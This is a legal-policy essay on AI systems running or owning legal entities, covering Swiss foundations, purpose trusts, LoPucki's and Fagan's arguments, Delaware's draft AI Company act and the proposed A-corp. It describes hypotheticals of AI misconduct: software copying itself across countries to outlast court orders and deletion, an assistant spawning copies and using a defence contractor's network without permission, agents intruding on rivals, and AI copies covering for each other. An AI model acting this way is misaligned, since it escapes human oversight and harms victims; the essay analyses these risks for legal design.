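A foundation never has members. In Swiss law it is a fund that someone has dedicated to a purpose, and Bayern and colleagues think that an archive with a public mission would qualify. The founder would still need people, because the Swiss government expects at least three human trustees. A public authority also supervises the foundation permanently.

The foundation must also benefit someone, though this can be the general public. If its only purpose were to keep an AI system running for the system's own sake, it might be invalid because it would have no beneficiaries. Swiss foundations therefore show that a system can have supervisors without an owner. The founder of the archive would get protection from owners who want its money, but not the freedom from human oversight she hoped for.

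A purpose trust holds property for a purpose instead of a person. People have long used trusts to provide for pets, as Bayern's 2016 article notes. The property still has a legal owner, the trustee, who must use it for the stated purpose. Under the Uniform Trust Code, which most American states have adopted in some form, a purpose trust is enforceable for no more than 21 years unless it is charitable or provides for the care of an animal. The code also lets a court appoint someone to enforce the trust. A trust with this time limit would suit a short project better than a perpetual archive.

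### LoPucki's case against ownerless entities

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity that software controls without any human participation. He argues that software is more dangerous when it controls a legal entity than when it acts alone. A program that is not a legal person could encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it would struggle to spend the money because it could not rent property, open a bank account or enforce a contract. A fake human identity might help, but someone could expose it. An LLC would give the program a genuine identity, in some places for as little as $70.

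Bayern had argued that software can already do all this with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki gives three reasons why having no human is worse than having one. First, even an unscrupulous person would usually refuse to do some things. Second, the state can imprison a person, and friends and family can shame them. Third, software can copy itself into new entities in several countries, so a court order against one does not stop the others.

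The last reason is a problem for Kurki's suggestion that the threat of deletion could deter a system that pursues a goal. LoPucki accepts that punishment might deter such a system from using a particular method, but not from pursuing the goal. If other copies can pursue the same goal, the threat of deleting one may not deter the system.

He then gives four reasons why governments would struggle to stop these entities.

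The claim that software can lawfully have exclusive control of a company is well supported for pairs of American LLCs. LoPucki thinks it is also true of Delaware corporations, and he registered one, BA 230 Corporation, to test this. Its certificate provides that it has no board and that an LLC manages it, and the state accepted the filing. However, a filing office's acceptance is not a court ruling, and Fagan reads Delaware law as requiring human directors.

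**Entities can move easily.** An LLC can form a new company elsewhere, transfer its assets to it and dissolve. Whether any human must be in control then depends on the law where the new company is registered. But changing the registration does not move the business itself, and LoPucki acknowledges that a government can seize assets on its territory and set conditions for foreign companies that do business there. Governments have mostly chosen not to set such conditions on internal control. If the archive's servers were in Virginia, a Virginia court could order their seizure wherever the LLC was registered. LoPucki also assumes, without argument, that governments will fail to regulate the software directly.

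**States do not know who controls the entities they register.** LoPucki wrote in 2018 that a disclosure bill had been before Congress for nine years and had little chance of passing, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. From 2024 the Act required most small companies to report the individuals who owned or controlled them, and the Treasury assumed in its guidance that every company would have at least one. An ownerless entity would have had to break the law, either by not filing or by reporting a fictitious person. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, including any LLC that used Bayern's method.

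Britain has kept and tightened its disclosure rules. Since 2016, companies and LLPs have had to identify the people with significant control over them, and in November 2025 those people began having to verify their identities. A company may still lawfully report that it has no such person. Such rules can make an ownerless entity easier to find, but they do not prevent one from existing unless the law also treats such a report as a reason to investigate or refuse registration.

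**States compete for registrations.** In the mid-2000s, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from registering companies and other entities. LoPucki expects governments that rely on this revenue to keep reducing what they require of the entities they register. The evidence since 2018 is mixed. Congress overrode the competition with a law that applied in every state, but the Treasury then undid most of its effect. Delaware's draft act would dissolve an AI company left without a member, which would be surprising if states were simply racing to deregulate.

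### Systems that lose their owner by accident

A system could also become ownerless by accident. The sole member of an LLC might die without heirs, or a parent company might dissolve and forget about a small subsidiary. A system under a guardian could also lose the guardian. Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter whose ownership records disappear. The software would keep gathering articles, charging subscribers and paying its bills. Grace periods such as New York's 180 days can help if a successor comes forward. If nobody does, the LLC may dissolve in law while its software keeps trading.

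In Fagan's main hypothetical, an AI system sets up its own business. Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI to search patent records for inventions that could link existing ones, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds some promising inventions that nobody has patented. It forms a company, Orphan, Inc., which uses them in medical diagnostic software and makes a great deal of money. Fagan doubts that current law would allow a company with no people behind it to last, so he supposes that a legislature has changed the rules.

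The first problem is who pays if the diagnostic software harms someone. Parent is responsible for what Orphan AI does before the new company exists, whether a court regards the system as a tool or an agent. Once the company exists, Parent no longer has control and may have been unable to foresee the harm. Fagan thinks the law could still make Parent strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

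Parent's liability would have to be based on its decision to build and release the system. If it were based only on Parent's ownership of Orphan, Inc., the usual limit on owners' liability would protect Parent.

The second problem is who owns what Orphan AI has made. Fagan would again apply accession and award it to Parent, as the law awards a calf to the owner of the cow. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a calf needs its mother and Orphan AI can manage without Parent. A closer parallel is the rule that when two people's contributions are combined into one product, it goes to whoever contributed the more valuable part. Parent contributed Orphan AI itself. Fagan also argues that firms would invest less in such systems if they could not keep the results, so he rejects dividing the profits.

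The example makes this conclusion look easier than it is. Orphan, Inc.'s product depends entirely on inventions that Fagan treats as Parent's, so Parent could recover their value under intellectual property law without relying on accession. The case would be harder if Orphan, Inc. had earned $1 million using only public knowledge. The argument about investment would still favour Parent, but Orphan, Inc. might also have lenders and customers with unpaid claims.

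If Parent owned the company, it would receive whatever was left after those debts were paid. If Parent owned the $1 million directly, it could take the money before the creditors did. Fagan does not distinguish between these two outcomes, and the first fits company law much better.

### Abandoned property and heirless estates

The law of lost and abandoned property offers several possible approaches when nobody can trace an AI system's owner. The table gives the usual common-law rules, but these vary by state, and statutes often override them.

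| Situation | Who may take the property? | Does the former owner keep a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by accident | The finder | Yes |
| Put down on purpose and forgotten | The owner of the premises, for safekeeping | Yes |
| Abandoned on purpose | The first person to take possession | No |
| Left by someone who died without heirs | The state, after payment of debts | There is no surviving owner |

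Fagan says abandoned property goes to the owner of the premises, but that is closer to the usual rule for forgotten property. The distinction matters for an AI system because losing something does not end ownership. If a firm carelessly loses track of its freight agent, it still owns the agent, and a victim can argue that the firm should have kept better records. Fagan would limit this by analogy with captured wild animals, which the law treats as wild again if they stay at large too long.

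Abandonment is riskier, because a firm might use it to escape a debt. Courts have resisted this with land. In 1995 a Pennsylvania appeals court held that a couple could not abandon a building plot to avoid its annual fees. A similar rule for AI systems would stop a firm from disowning its freight agent after a fire to avoid paying for the damage.

The rules for finders decide who gets a valuable object, but an orphaned business also has obligations. The newsletter may owe money to its hosting company and issues to subscribers who have paid for the year. The rules for heirless estates are a better model, because a court can appoint an administrator to collect the property and pay the creditors before the state takes the rest. English law has a rougher version for companies. A dissolved company's remaining property passes to the Crown, but an unpaid creditor can ask a court to restore the company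 to the register.

Fagan opposes making the state the automatic owner of untraceable AI systems. He argues that legal title would not give officials control of encrypted software on other people's servers, and that state ownership would discourage others from trying to capture the software. He would rather rely on whoever gains access first, with the government or a charity paying a bounty if the system is harmful or not worth the effort of capturing.

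That objection is reasonable for software that nobody can locate or open, but much weaker for money in a bank account, which the bank can hand over. A legislature could use both approaches, with an administrator for the company's assets and debts and a bounty for the software.

Neither approach guarantees that someone will switch the system off. The Crown can disclaim property it does not want, and bounty hunters will ignore a system if capturing it costs more than the reward. An unprofitable system with a prepaid hosting contract could keep running until the contract expired, and nobody would have a duty to stop it.

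## What would Delaware's proposed AI company demand of its one owner?

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), in the text dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, and would dissolve if it lost that owner. On paper, at least, this would rule out an ownerless company. The member would have heavier duties than an ordinary shareholder, chiefly a duty to keep the company funded, and would get limited liability in return. How much protection that gives is less clear than most accounts suggest.

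### One member and one AI manager

Suppose the paint maker moves its freight agent into a new company, Freight AIC. The paint maker becomes the member and designates the agent as manager. The agent then runs the business, and ownership alone does not let the paint maker sign contracts for the company. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention", so an agent that needed an employee's approval for every booking might not qualify as a manager.

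The paint maker can still read all the company's records, change the agent's structure and training, amend the operating agreement and dissolve the company whenever it likes. If the company has no AI agent, the paint maker must run the business itself and designate a new agent within 30 days.

The member must be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so two AICs could not own each other as LoPucki thinks two LLCs can. A member that dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt automatically stops being the member, and the AIC then dissolves. No operating agreement could override this rule, unlike the 90-day rule, which Bayern's founder could opt out of in hers.

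Under this rule, Freight AIC would have to close if its parent went bankrupt, even if Freight AIC were profitable, unless federal bankruptcy law overrode the state rule. An ordinary subsidiary normally survives its parent's bankruptcy, and the parent's creditors can sell it as a going business.

These restrictions apply only to the immediate owner. An AIC can own property, which would normally include all the shares in an LLC, and that LLC could be the member of a second AIC. If two ordinary Delaware LLCs owned each other, either could also be an AIC's member, because the draft has no test of who owns the member. Officials screening applications could ask about such arrangements and refuse them. A statute meant to guarantee a human owner would have to require tracing ownership up to a human.

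### Why the first owners would all be companies

The draft's definition of a member includes human beings, but no individual could form an AIC during the trial. One part of the draft creates the AIC, and the other creates a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which the state waives some rules so that firms can test something under supervision. The sandbox is the only way to form an AIC, and an applicant must be an entity organised under Delaware law. The draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals.

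The mention of individuals may be meant for a later stage. In June, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI Commission that she wants to move the AIC law from the sandbox into permanent state law if the agents prove beneficial, according to the news site Spotlight Delaware.

For now, the rule adds a link to the chain of responsibility. Freight AIC answers for what the agent does, the member answers for its own duties to Freight AIC, and the people who own the member are behind a second layer of limited liability. If the paint maker did not want to be the member itself, it could set up a holding LLC to be the member instead. The draft partly addresses this problem by requiring an applicant to prove, when it applies, that it is adequately capitalised and that the AIC will be too. Afterwards the member must keep the AIC funded, but no provision requires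 it to keep a reserve of its own.

Human beings serve mainly as contacts in the scheme. The application must name an individual who will deal with the regulators. The member must also tell the AIC's registered agent, the local office that accepts legal papers, which individual can act for the member. This representative consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts but does not take on the member's duties or debts.

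### Loyalty, care and paperwork

Under the proposed act, the member "owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care", which is unusual. Delaware law places such duties on directors, on controlling owners, and on LLC managers unless the LLC agreement removes them, but not on shareholders simply for owning shares. An AIC's manager is software whose only stated duty is to follow the act and the operating agreement, and the duties a human manager would have had fall on the owner instead.

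It is hard to tell what the duty of loyalty would require. Delaware courts have long let directors run a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary for its parent's benefit, so the paint maker could probably have Freight AIC give the paint maker's goods priority over the neighbours'. Loyalty would matter more once the company was close to failing and its creditors had more at stake than its owner. The duty of care is easier to picture. An owner who never looked at the manager's bookings might breach it, but the duty can hardly require the owner to check each one, because the manager must by definition work without routine human supervision.

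The member's duties would be hard to enforce because only the member may sue in the AIC's name. If the paint maker neglected the agent, the company's claim would be against the paint maker, and the paint maker would decide whether to bring it. A later owner might sue, or a receiver whom a court had appointed to close the company. The member may also be able to waive the duties altogether, with no other member to object. Removing the duties of loyalty and care is not on the draft's list of things an operating agreement may not do, though the agreement cannot excuse bad faith, intentional misconduct or wilful violations of law.

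The duty to keep records is firmer. Both the member and the agent must keep a signed record of every action they take. The member must keep the test records for at least two years after it leaves the sandbox, and the sandbox rules define records to include all of an agent's inputs and outputs. A freight agent's records would therefore include every price it compared. A carrier suing Freight AIC would have much better evidence than in an ordinary dispute, including of what the paint maker had seen.

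Finally, the member must wind up the company when it dissolves by collecting its assets, paying its debts and closing the business. The member may keep whatever is left. Known creditors must get at least 120 days' notice to submit a claim. Others have three years to sue after the company publishes a notice in a newspaper.

If the AIC dissolves because it has lost its member, the last member's legal representative "may" wind it up but does not have to. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint a receiver if someone asks. This is better than what happened with Fagan's orphaned newsletter, but the software could still run for a time after the company dissolved, with nobody having a duty to stop it.

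### The capital test

The member's main duty is to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must meet five conditions at once. It must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. The other two conditions are arithmetical:

- total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital amount
- cash and cash equivalents ≥ minimum capital amount

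The Secretary of State would set the minimum capital amount, for which the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $100,000 and Freight AIC owed carriers and other suppliers $250,000, its assets would have to exceed $350,000. At least $100,000 of those assets would have to be cash or something close to it, such as government bills that mature within three months. Money pledged as security for a loan would not count as cash. The other assets could be unpaid customer invoices or software, which might be worth little in a forced sale.

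A court could find Freight AIC undercapitalised for its business even if its accounts met both formulas. A company that books freight for flammable goods, for example, may need much more than $100,000 of spare capital. The draft does not say how much is enough. This leaves an owner unsure of its position, but it also stops owners from buying limited liability for a fixed minimum sum.

The member's first contribution must be in cash or cash equivalents. The company may pay profits to the member only if it would still pass the test after the payment. Either the agent or the member can decide on a payment. A member that knowingly accepts more than is allowed must pay back the excess.

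### The shield and its exceptions

As with an LLC, the member would not owe the company's debts merely because it is the member. Creditors can try to get round limited liability by arguing that a company was just an instrument of its owner or that it acted as the owner's agent. Under a further rule, neither argument would be enough to make the member liable if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act in question.

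In their Fortune commentary *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a failure to capitalise the company as an exception to the liability shield. The proposed text is narrower, because if the AIC was short of capital, the victim could use the two arguments again but would still have to win one.

However much money the company has, the member is liable in two cases. The first is using the AIC for fraud or for a wilful violation of law. The second is causing or allowing business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's statement of purpose, a public description of what the company does.

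The first exception covers more than deliberate violations, because the draft also defines a violation as wilful when the violator should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. If the paint maker told the agent to book thinner as ordinary cargo without checking the rules on dangerous goods, it might lose the shield. If the agent booked it that way on its own initiative, the victims would have to show that the paint maker had "used" the company to break the law, which would be much harder.

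The second exception can apply when the owner does nothing. Suppose the statement of purpose limits Freight AIC to non-hazardous goods, and its records show three months of paint thinner shipments. The paint maker could read those records at any time, so a court might well find that it should have known about the shipments. This gives the owner a reason to read the records, and to describe the purpose as broadly as the Secretary of State will accept, although the draft requires a "reasonably detailed" description.

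The draft also leaves the member liable under other laws for its own conduct, so the carrier could still sue the paint maker for negligence over a faulty product list.

### What the agent knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on a state of mind. For example, a person generally commits fraud only if she knows that what she says is false or does not care whether it is true. The draft uses presumptions so that courts do not have to decide whether software can know anything.

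The agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to have intended whatever it did or told someone else to do, along with the consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen.

This presumption would make it hard for Freight AIC to plead ignorance. A general-purpose model has almost certainly learned from its training data that paint thinner burns, even if nothing in the booking prompted the agent to consider it. No employer has to answer for everything its clerk could have worked out, and a model trained on much of the internet can derive a vast number of facts, some of them only with more computing time than any booking would justify. The term "presumption" suggests that the company could rebut it, but the draft does not specify what evidence would be enough.

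None of this extends to the member. Freight AIC could be liable for fraud because of what its agent could have derived, while the paint maker, which had seen nothing, would keep its protection. The draft also treats outsiders as knowing everything in the company's public filings, so a carrier that took a booking for thinner could not claim it was unaware that Freight AIC dealt only in non-hazardous goods.

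### Does the duty to top up capital undo the shield?

The fire in the earlier example cost a carrier and its customers $2 million. Suppose that Freight AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, with assets of $360,000, and that a court later orders it to pay the full loss.

| | Before the fire | After the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities | $250,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Minimum capital amount (assumed) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
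| Assets must exceed | $350,000 | $2,350,000 |
| Assets held | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Shortfall | None | Just over $1,990,000 |

The member owes the AIC further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this obligation on the AIC's behalf. Under a literal reading, the carrier could not sue the paint maker for the fire, but it could sue to make the paint maker contribute the $1.99 million that Freight AIC now lacks, and then collect its judgment from Freight AIC. The paint maker would pay almost as much as it would without the shield, but through Freight AIC.

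This is only one reading of the text, and no published commentary appears to work through it. A court would have good reasons to reject it. Under the shield, the member is not liable for the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. The rule protecting the owner of a company that was adequately capitalised at the time of the act would also achieve very little if the same owner had to cover any later shortfall. The word "keep" could mean maintaining a healthy company's reserves rather than rescuing a failed one. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the point was to ensure owners "are not automatically liable" for the entity's debts.

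The carrier can answer some of this. A contribution is the member's own debt to the company, separate from the company's debt to the carrier. Under the draft, the member's own dissolution or inability to pay also does not excuse the contribution, which suggests that the obligation was meant to survive a crisis.

The paint maker might try to avoid contributing capital by dissolving Freight AIC, since a company that is only winding up no longer needs capital to stay in business. But dissolution could come too late, because the test counts contingent liabilities, which are debts that depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit. The duty to contribute may therefore arise soon after the fire, long before the judgment. The amount would depend on the accounting method. If the claim had a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, the liability would be $800,000 under one method and zero under another.

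The AIC must also reimburse its member for amounts it incurs in lawsuits because of its membership, with exceptions for breaches of fiduciary duty and improper distributions but not for a failure to contribute capital. Read literally, the draft would let a paint maker that lost the carrier's lawsuit pay $1.99 million into Freight AIC and then ask for it back. No court is likely to accept that, but it suggests that the drafters had not fully worked out how the two sets of rules fit together.

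Jenkins's *Alternative Entities* (2026) mentions that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection, but does not give her reasons.

The narrower reading seems more likely to win because it fits both the shield's express words and its purpose. The carrier's argument is still good enough to bring to court, so a cautious owner would have to plan for it. Insurance could help, since an insurer's promise to pay could count as an asset against the claim, but the draft does not require the company to insure against harm to outsiders. A cheaper plan is to put a holding LLC between the paint maker and Freight AIC. The duty to top up would then fall on the LLC, and even on the broadest reading the carrier could collect only what the LLC had. The legislature could settle which reading is right with one sentence stating whether contributions have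 a limit. To keep a holding LLC from defeating the claim, it would have to require the member to keep enough money of its own.

### Supervision by the state

An applicant would have to submit a plan for the test, a list of risks to customers and the public, and a list of the state rules it wants to be exempt from. It would also have to swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent, and describe how it would promptly stop any unauthorised activity. The Secretary of State's office would have ten business days to review the application. A Sandbox Committee would then normally decide within 30 days of the filing, with extensions available.

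The committee would have ten voting members: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, the chair of the AI Commission, four people appointed by the Governor and two appointed by the Secretary. Four legislators would attend without a vote. The Secretary would chair the committee and run the sandbox day to day, personally or through a delegate.

The committee cannot exempt an AIC from a rule if the state agency that administers the rule refuses, and criminal and consumer protection laws apply in full. An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AI company could operate something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he replied "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would do that in the real world. The committee would have to rely on its own judgement to turn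 down such an application.

The member would have 24 months from the day its AIC gets a registration number to complete its test. It could test only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities, so individuals are excluded. An AIC could therefore book freight for a factory, but apparently could not run a shop like Andon Market that sells to the public. This is a significant protection for consumers, if it is intentional.

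Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose several facts:

- who its member is and how to contact it
- that the member has a liability shield for these transactions
- that the state does not endorse the product
- when the test will end
- where to complain

A counterparty that goes ahead also agrees to bring any dispute over the transaction to the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. Disclosure helps a factory, which can demand a guarantee from the paint maker or go elsewhere, but not a driver injured by the burning lorry, who never chose to deal with Freight AIC. The driver is, however, not bound to sue in the Court of Chancery.

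The state's shutdown powers are broad. The Secretary or her delegate may immediately suspend a member or revoke its place in the sandbox, and may order the AIC to dissolve. Either official needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the member has broken the rules or is about to. The grounds include conduct that is merely "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State". The member can appeal to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, and the committee's decision is final. Nobody can appeal the approval of an application either, so a neighbour who feared the test would have no better access to the courts than the company. Software may be doing harm every minute, which is a good reason to let an official act first, but not a reason to prevent a judge from reviewing the decision a month later.

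A dissolution order is also addressed to the company, and dissolving the company does not stop the software. The member would have to switch the agent off, which is why the member's sworn statement that it can do so matters.

Much of this would be hidden from the public. A certificate of formation is public, so anyone could look up an AIC's name, member and purpose. But what the member submits to the regulators, including its reports on the test, is exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, though other agencies, grand juries and state auditors could see it. If regulators investigated a complaint, even the member could not publish the findings unless a law required it to.

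The committee would have to publish a final report, but the act could expire before the report was due. The sandbox would close 30 months after it started, the report would be due up to six months later, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment. If the state took the full six months allowed to start the sandbox, the act would expire on about the day the sandbox closed. Legislators would then have to decide whether to extend the law without the report. Some creditors would still have most of their three years left to sue. The draft has no provision for them, although Delaware's general rules on lapsed statutes might preserve their claims.

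### The sponsors' case and the objections to it

The proposal grew out of a joint resolution that Delaware's legislature considered in 2025. The resolution offered a path to a sandbox but could not create one without further legislation (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that one of its subcommittees was working on a framework, using the ideas of a separate group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed.

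Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will run businesses anyway, offshore if necessary, and that the law should give them a form it can deal with. An AIC would be a "defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach", with capital behind it and officials able to shut it down. They compare it to the corporation and the public benefit corporation, which were controversial when they were new. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, made a similar case in June. He said the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and argued that it was unclear who was accountable when such agents went wrong.

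The argument about accountability is weaker than it looks. When a bank or a paint maker uses an agent as a tool, the law already holds the firm liable for the whole debt. Moving the agent into an AIC would make a smaller company liable instead. The argument would be much stronger for agents whose operators nobody can find, but those operators are unlikely to apply to a programme that requires their names, addresses and criminal records. The sponsors argue more convincingly that a supervised test would produce evidence about how such companies behave. The activity logs alone could be very useful, if enough people got to see them.

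Money is also a motive. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Delaware already collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees on companies, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so even 10,000 of them would add only $10 million, or half of one per cent of that sum. Delaware would presumably benefit more from strengthening its position as the place where new kinds of company start.

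Critics have also asked who shaped the proposal. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI systems for legal and compliance work. He and Patibanda-Sanchez state in their article that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for industry's involvement. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* called it "the catch" that the official who would run the scheme had written the plan with the founder of the firm building it.

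That describes the article more accurately than the bill, whose principal author is Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at a Wilmington firm. It is uncertain how much Norm Ai influenced the text. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, reports that Norm Ai took part in the drafting, and that an agent's contract would bind an AIC only if a compliance system could prove that the agent had authority. Such a rule would benefit sellers of compliance systems, but it is not in the draft of 2 June. Norm Ai still has a conflict of interest, because it is helping to design the conditions under which AICs operate and may sell to them.

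Secrecy makes this harder for outsiders to judge. At a quarterly meeting of the AI Commission in 2025, Callahan described the sandbox as a place to test agents "with regulators, and the public, involved from the start", Government Technology reported. That is hard to reconcile with the exemption from freedom of information law. Protecting trade secrets could justify withholding an agent's design, but it would hardly justify withholding the fact that the agent had caused an accident.

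Critics disagree about what is wrong with the shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous and that nobody had properly justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins wonders why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Lipton, by contrast, thinks the protection might not work. Both objections can be right. If a court limited the duty to top up capital, the victims of the fire could go largely unpaid, and if it enforced the duty in full, few firms would have a reason to form an AIC.

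### The inquiry in Congress and the bill's prospects

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to ask for documents about the proposal and details of any safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. In his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, he cited the "potential for harm" and a "lack of transparency" as concerns. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

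Comer may not have time to finish his inquiry, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, and of the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). His successor could continue the inquiry or drop it.

The Delaware bill is still a draft with no named sponsor. Representative Cyndie Romer, a member of the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. By then a new General Assembly will have been elected, and the details may have changed. Because the bill imposes a tax, the state constitution requires three-fifths of each house to approve it, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators.

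## Can people own a firm while AI systems run it?

People already own businesses that AI systems run from day to day, although the law treats each system as its owner's tool. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a company designed for this arrangement, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would manage, much as in Delaware's proposed single-owner company. Delaware's sponsors mainly want a defined target for lawsuits, while Arbel and colleagues also want the threat of losing the company's property to change how the AI managers behave.

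### Which human, and which AI system?

In the main example that Arbel and colleagues give, a householder with a slow internet connection accepts an AI assistant's offer to improve it. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a rival developer's model and an outside mapping service, and send small open-source models to look for nearby access points. Three months later two FBI agents arrive, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small models have shut down, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the new route.

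The first of the example's two problems is finding the person behind each action, which the paper calls thin identity. A court cannot decide whether the householder, a developer or the mapping service was careless until it knows whose agent did what. Banks have a similar task when they check who their customers are, but it is harder with AI agents. Starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a name or setting up a shell company, and anyone who uses agents has some reason to obscure their connection to them.

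The other problem, thick identity, is telling one AI actor from another. Arbel and colleagues think this matters because holding people liable will not prevent enough harm. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. If courts could punish only Walmart, they could not punish the one person who knew about the plan and could easily have stopped it. Owners often cannot predict what an AI agent will do, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of using one. A penalty that makes it harder for the agent to reach its goal might prevent harm that a penalty on the owner would not.

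Such a penalty has to fall on the right actor. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never change what Betty does. The law should treat the twins as two people and find a way to punish Betty.

Now suppose that each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. Punishing only the guilty twin no longer works, because the other will succeed for both of them. The law has to treat them as one actor and punish both. Whether the law should treat the twins as one actor or two therefore depends on whose success each twin cares about.

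We can usually count people by counting bodies. This fails for AI systems because one model can run as many copies, models from rival developers can work as a single team, and an agent can receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original is left. Behaviour is an unreliable guide, since two copies may act alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet dependably determine a system's goals from its weights.

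### How the company would work

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law recognise the company and ignore whatever is inside it, so they do not try to count the AI systems.

Suppose Maria, a retired haulier, forms an A-corp to book freight. The company is a legal person with its own identifying number. Maria must register as its owner, and any sale of her stake takes effect only once it is on the public record, as with land. She gives an AI manager the company's owner key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. A public registry holds a matching code, so a carrier's software can check a signature in a fraction of a second. Web browsers use the same technique to confirm they have reached a bank's real website.

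The manager can then issue tokens with narrower powers. One copy might be able to compare prices but spend nothing, while another could book lorries for up to $10,000 a load until Friday. If the registry lists these limits, a $12,000 booking fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit. A carrier dealing with a human clerk, by contrast, has to judge from appearances what the clerk's employer has authorised. An investigator can also use the signatures to trace a bad booking to the token, then the key, then Maria.

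The company's acts have legal effect only with a valid signature, and that signature would bind the company whatever the manager had intended. If the manager gives a disloyal agent too much authority, the company owes the resulting debts, and the manager has no remedy because the law does not recognize the manager's existence.

That last rule works for contracts, because a carrier can refuse an unsigned order, but it works much less well for harms outside contracts. An agent that broke into a competitor's booking system would have no reason to sign the intrusion, and if unsigned acts belonged to nobody, Maria's company could keep the benefit. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to show their credentials, but the competitor still wouldn't know whom to sue when an agent failed to do so. A statute could solve this by making a signature sufficient to bind the company, while letting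 victims prove in other ways that its agents had harmed them.

The human ownership requirement also needs more work. Read literally, it would stop a corporation such as the paint maker from owning an A-corp, which would exclude most of the firms likely to want one. If corporations could be owners as long as their own shareholders were identifiable, a listed company might qualify by naming thousands of shareholders, none of whom oversee the agents.

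It is also unclear how easily outsiders could learn Maria's name. Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans, but they also compare the credential to a credit card, where the shop sees a valid card and only the bank knows whose it is unless it is legally forced to say. In either case, an injured driver could sue the company by its number, but might need a court order to find out whether Maria had been careless.

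Maria would have limited liability, with the existing exceptions. She could still be liable, for instance, if she had left the company with too little capital or had ordered the wrongdoing herself. Arbel and colleagues reason that threatening Maria with liability achieves nothing if she could not have prevented the harm, and that limited liability would encourage people to register. They are willing to switch to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed.

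### Would AI managers look after the company's money?

The novel part of the proposal is an argument that A-corps would sort AI systems into sensible units by themselves. It has four steps:

1. An AI agent with a goal needs resources to reach it, above all computing power, without which it cannot run at all.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and it loses some of them whenever it has to pay damages or a fine. A competent manager will therefore avoid conduct that leads to either.
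3. For the same reason, the manager will give broad powers only to systems that it expects to pursue the same goal.
4. Companies whose managers judge this badly will run out of money and close.

Eventually, each surviving company would behave like a single actor with steady aims. A court could then influence it with fines, without knowing how many AI systems it contained.

Two AI travel agents illustrate how the third step might work. One copy of a model holds the company's key and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. The two may or may not be able to cooperate, so the first can start by letting the second research taxis to the airport and give it more powers later if that goes well, as a firm does with a new employee.

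The argument's great advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to know what any AI system really wants. But it relies on several assumptions, some much safer than others.

For this arrangement to work, AI agents must respond to legal costs. Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine should work as one more obstacle, since agents already change course when a tool fails or a method proves slow. They built an online simulation in which readers can vary the penalties and watch how language models react, but their paper reports no results from it. It is also easier for an agent to respond to a fine mentioned in its instructions than to remember the risk of one through a year of bookings.

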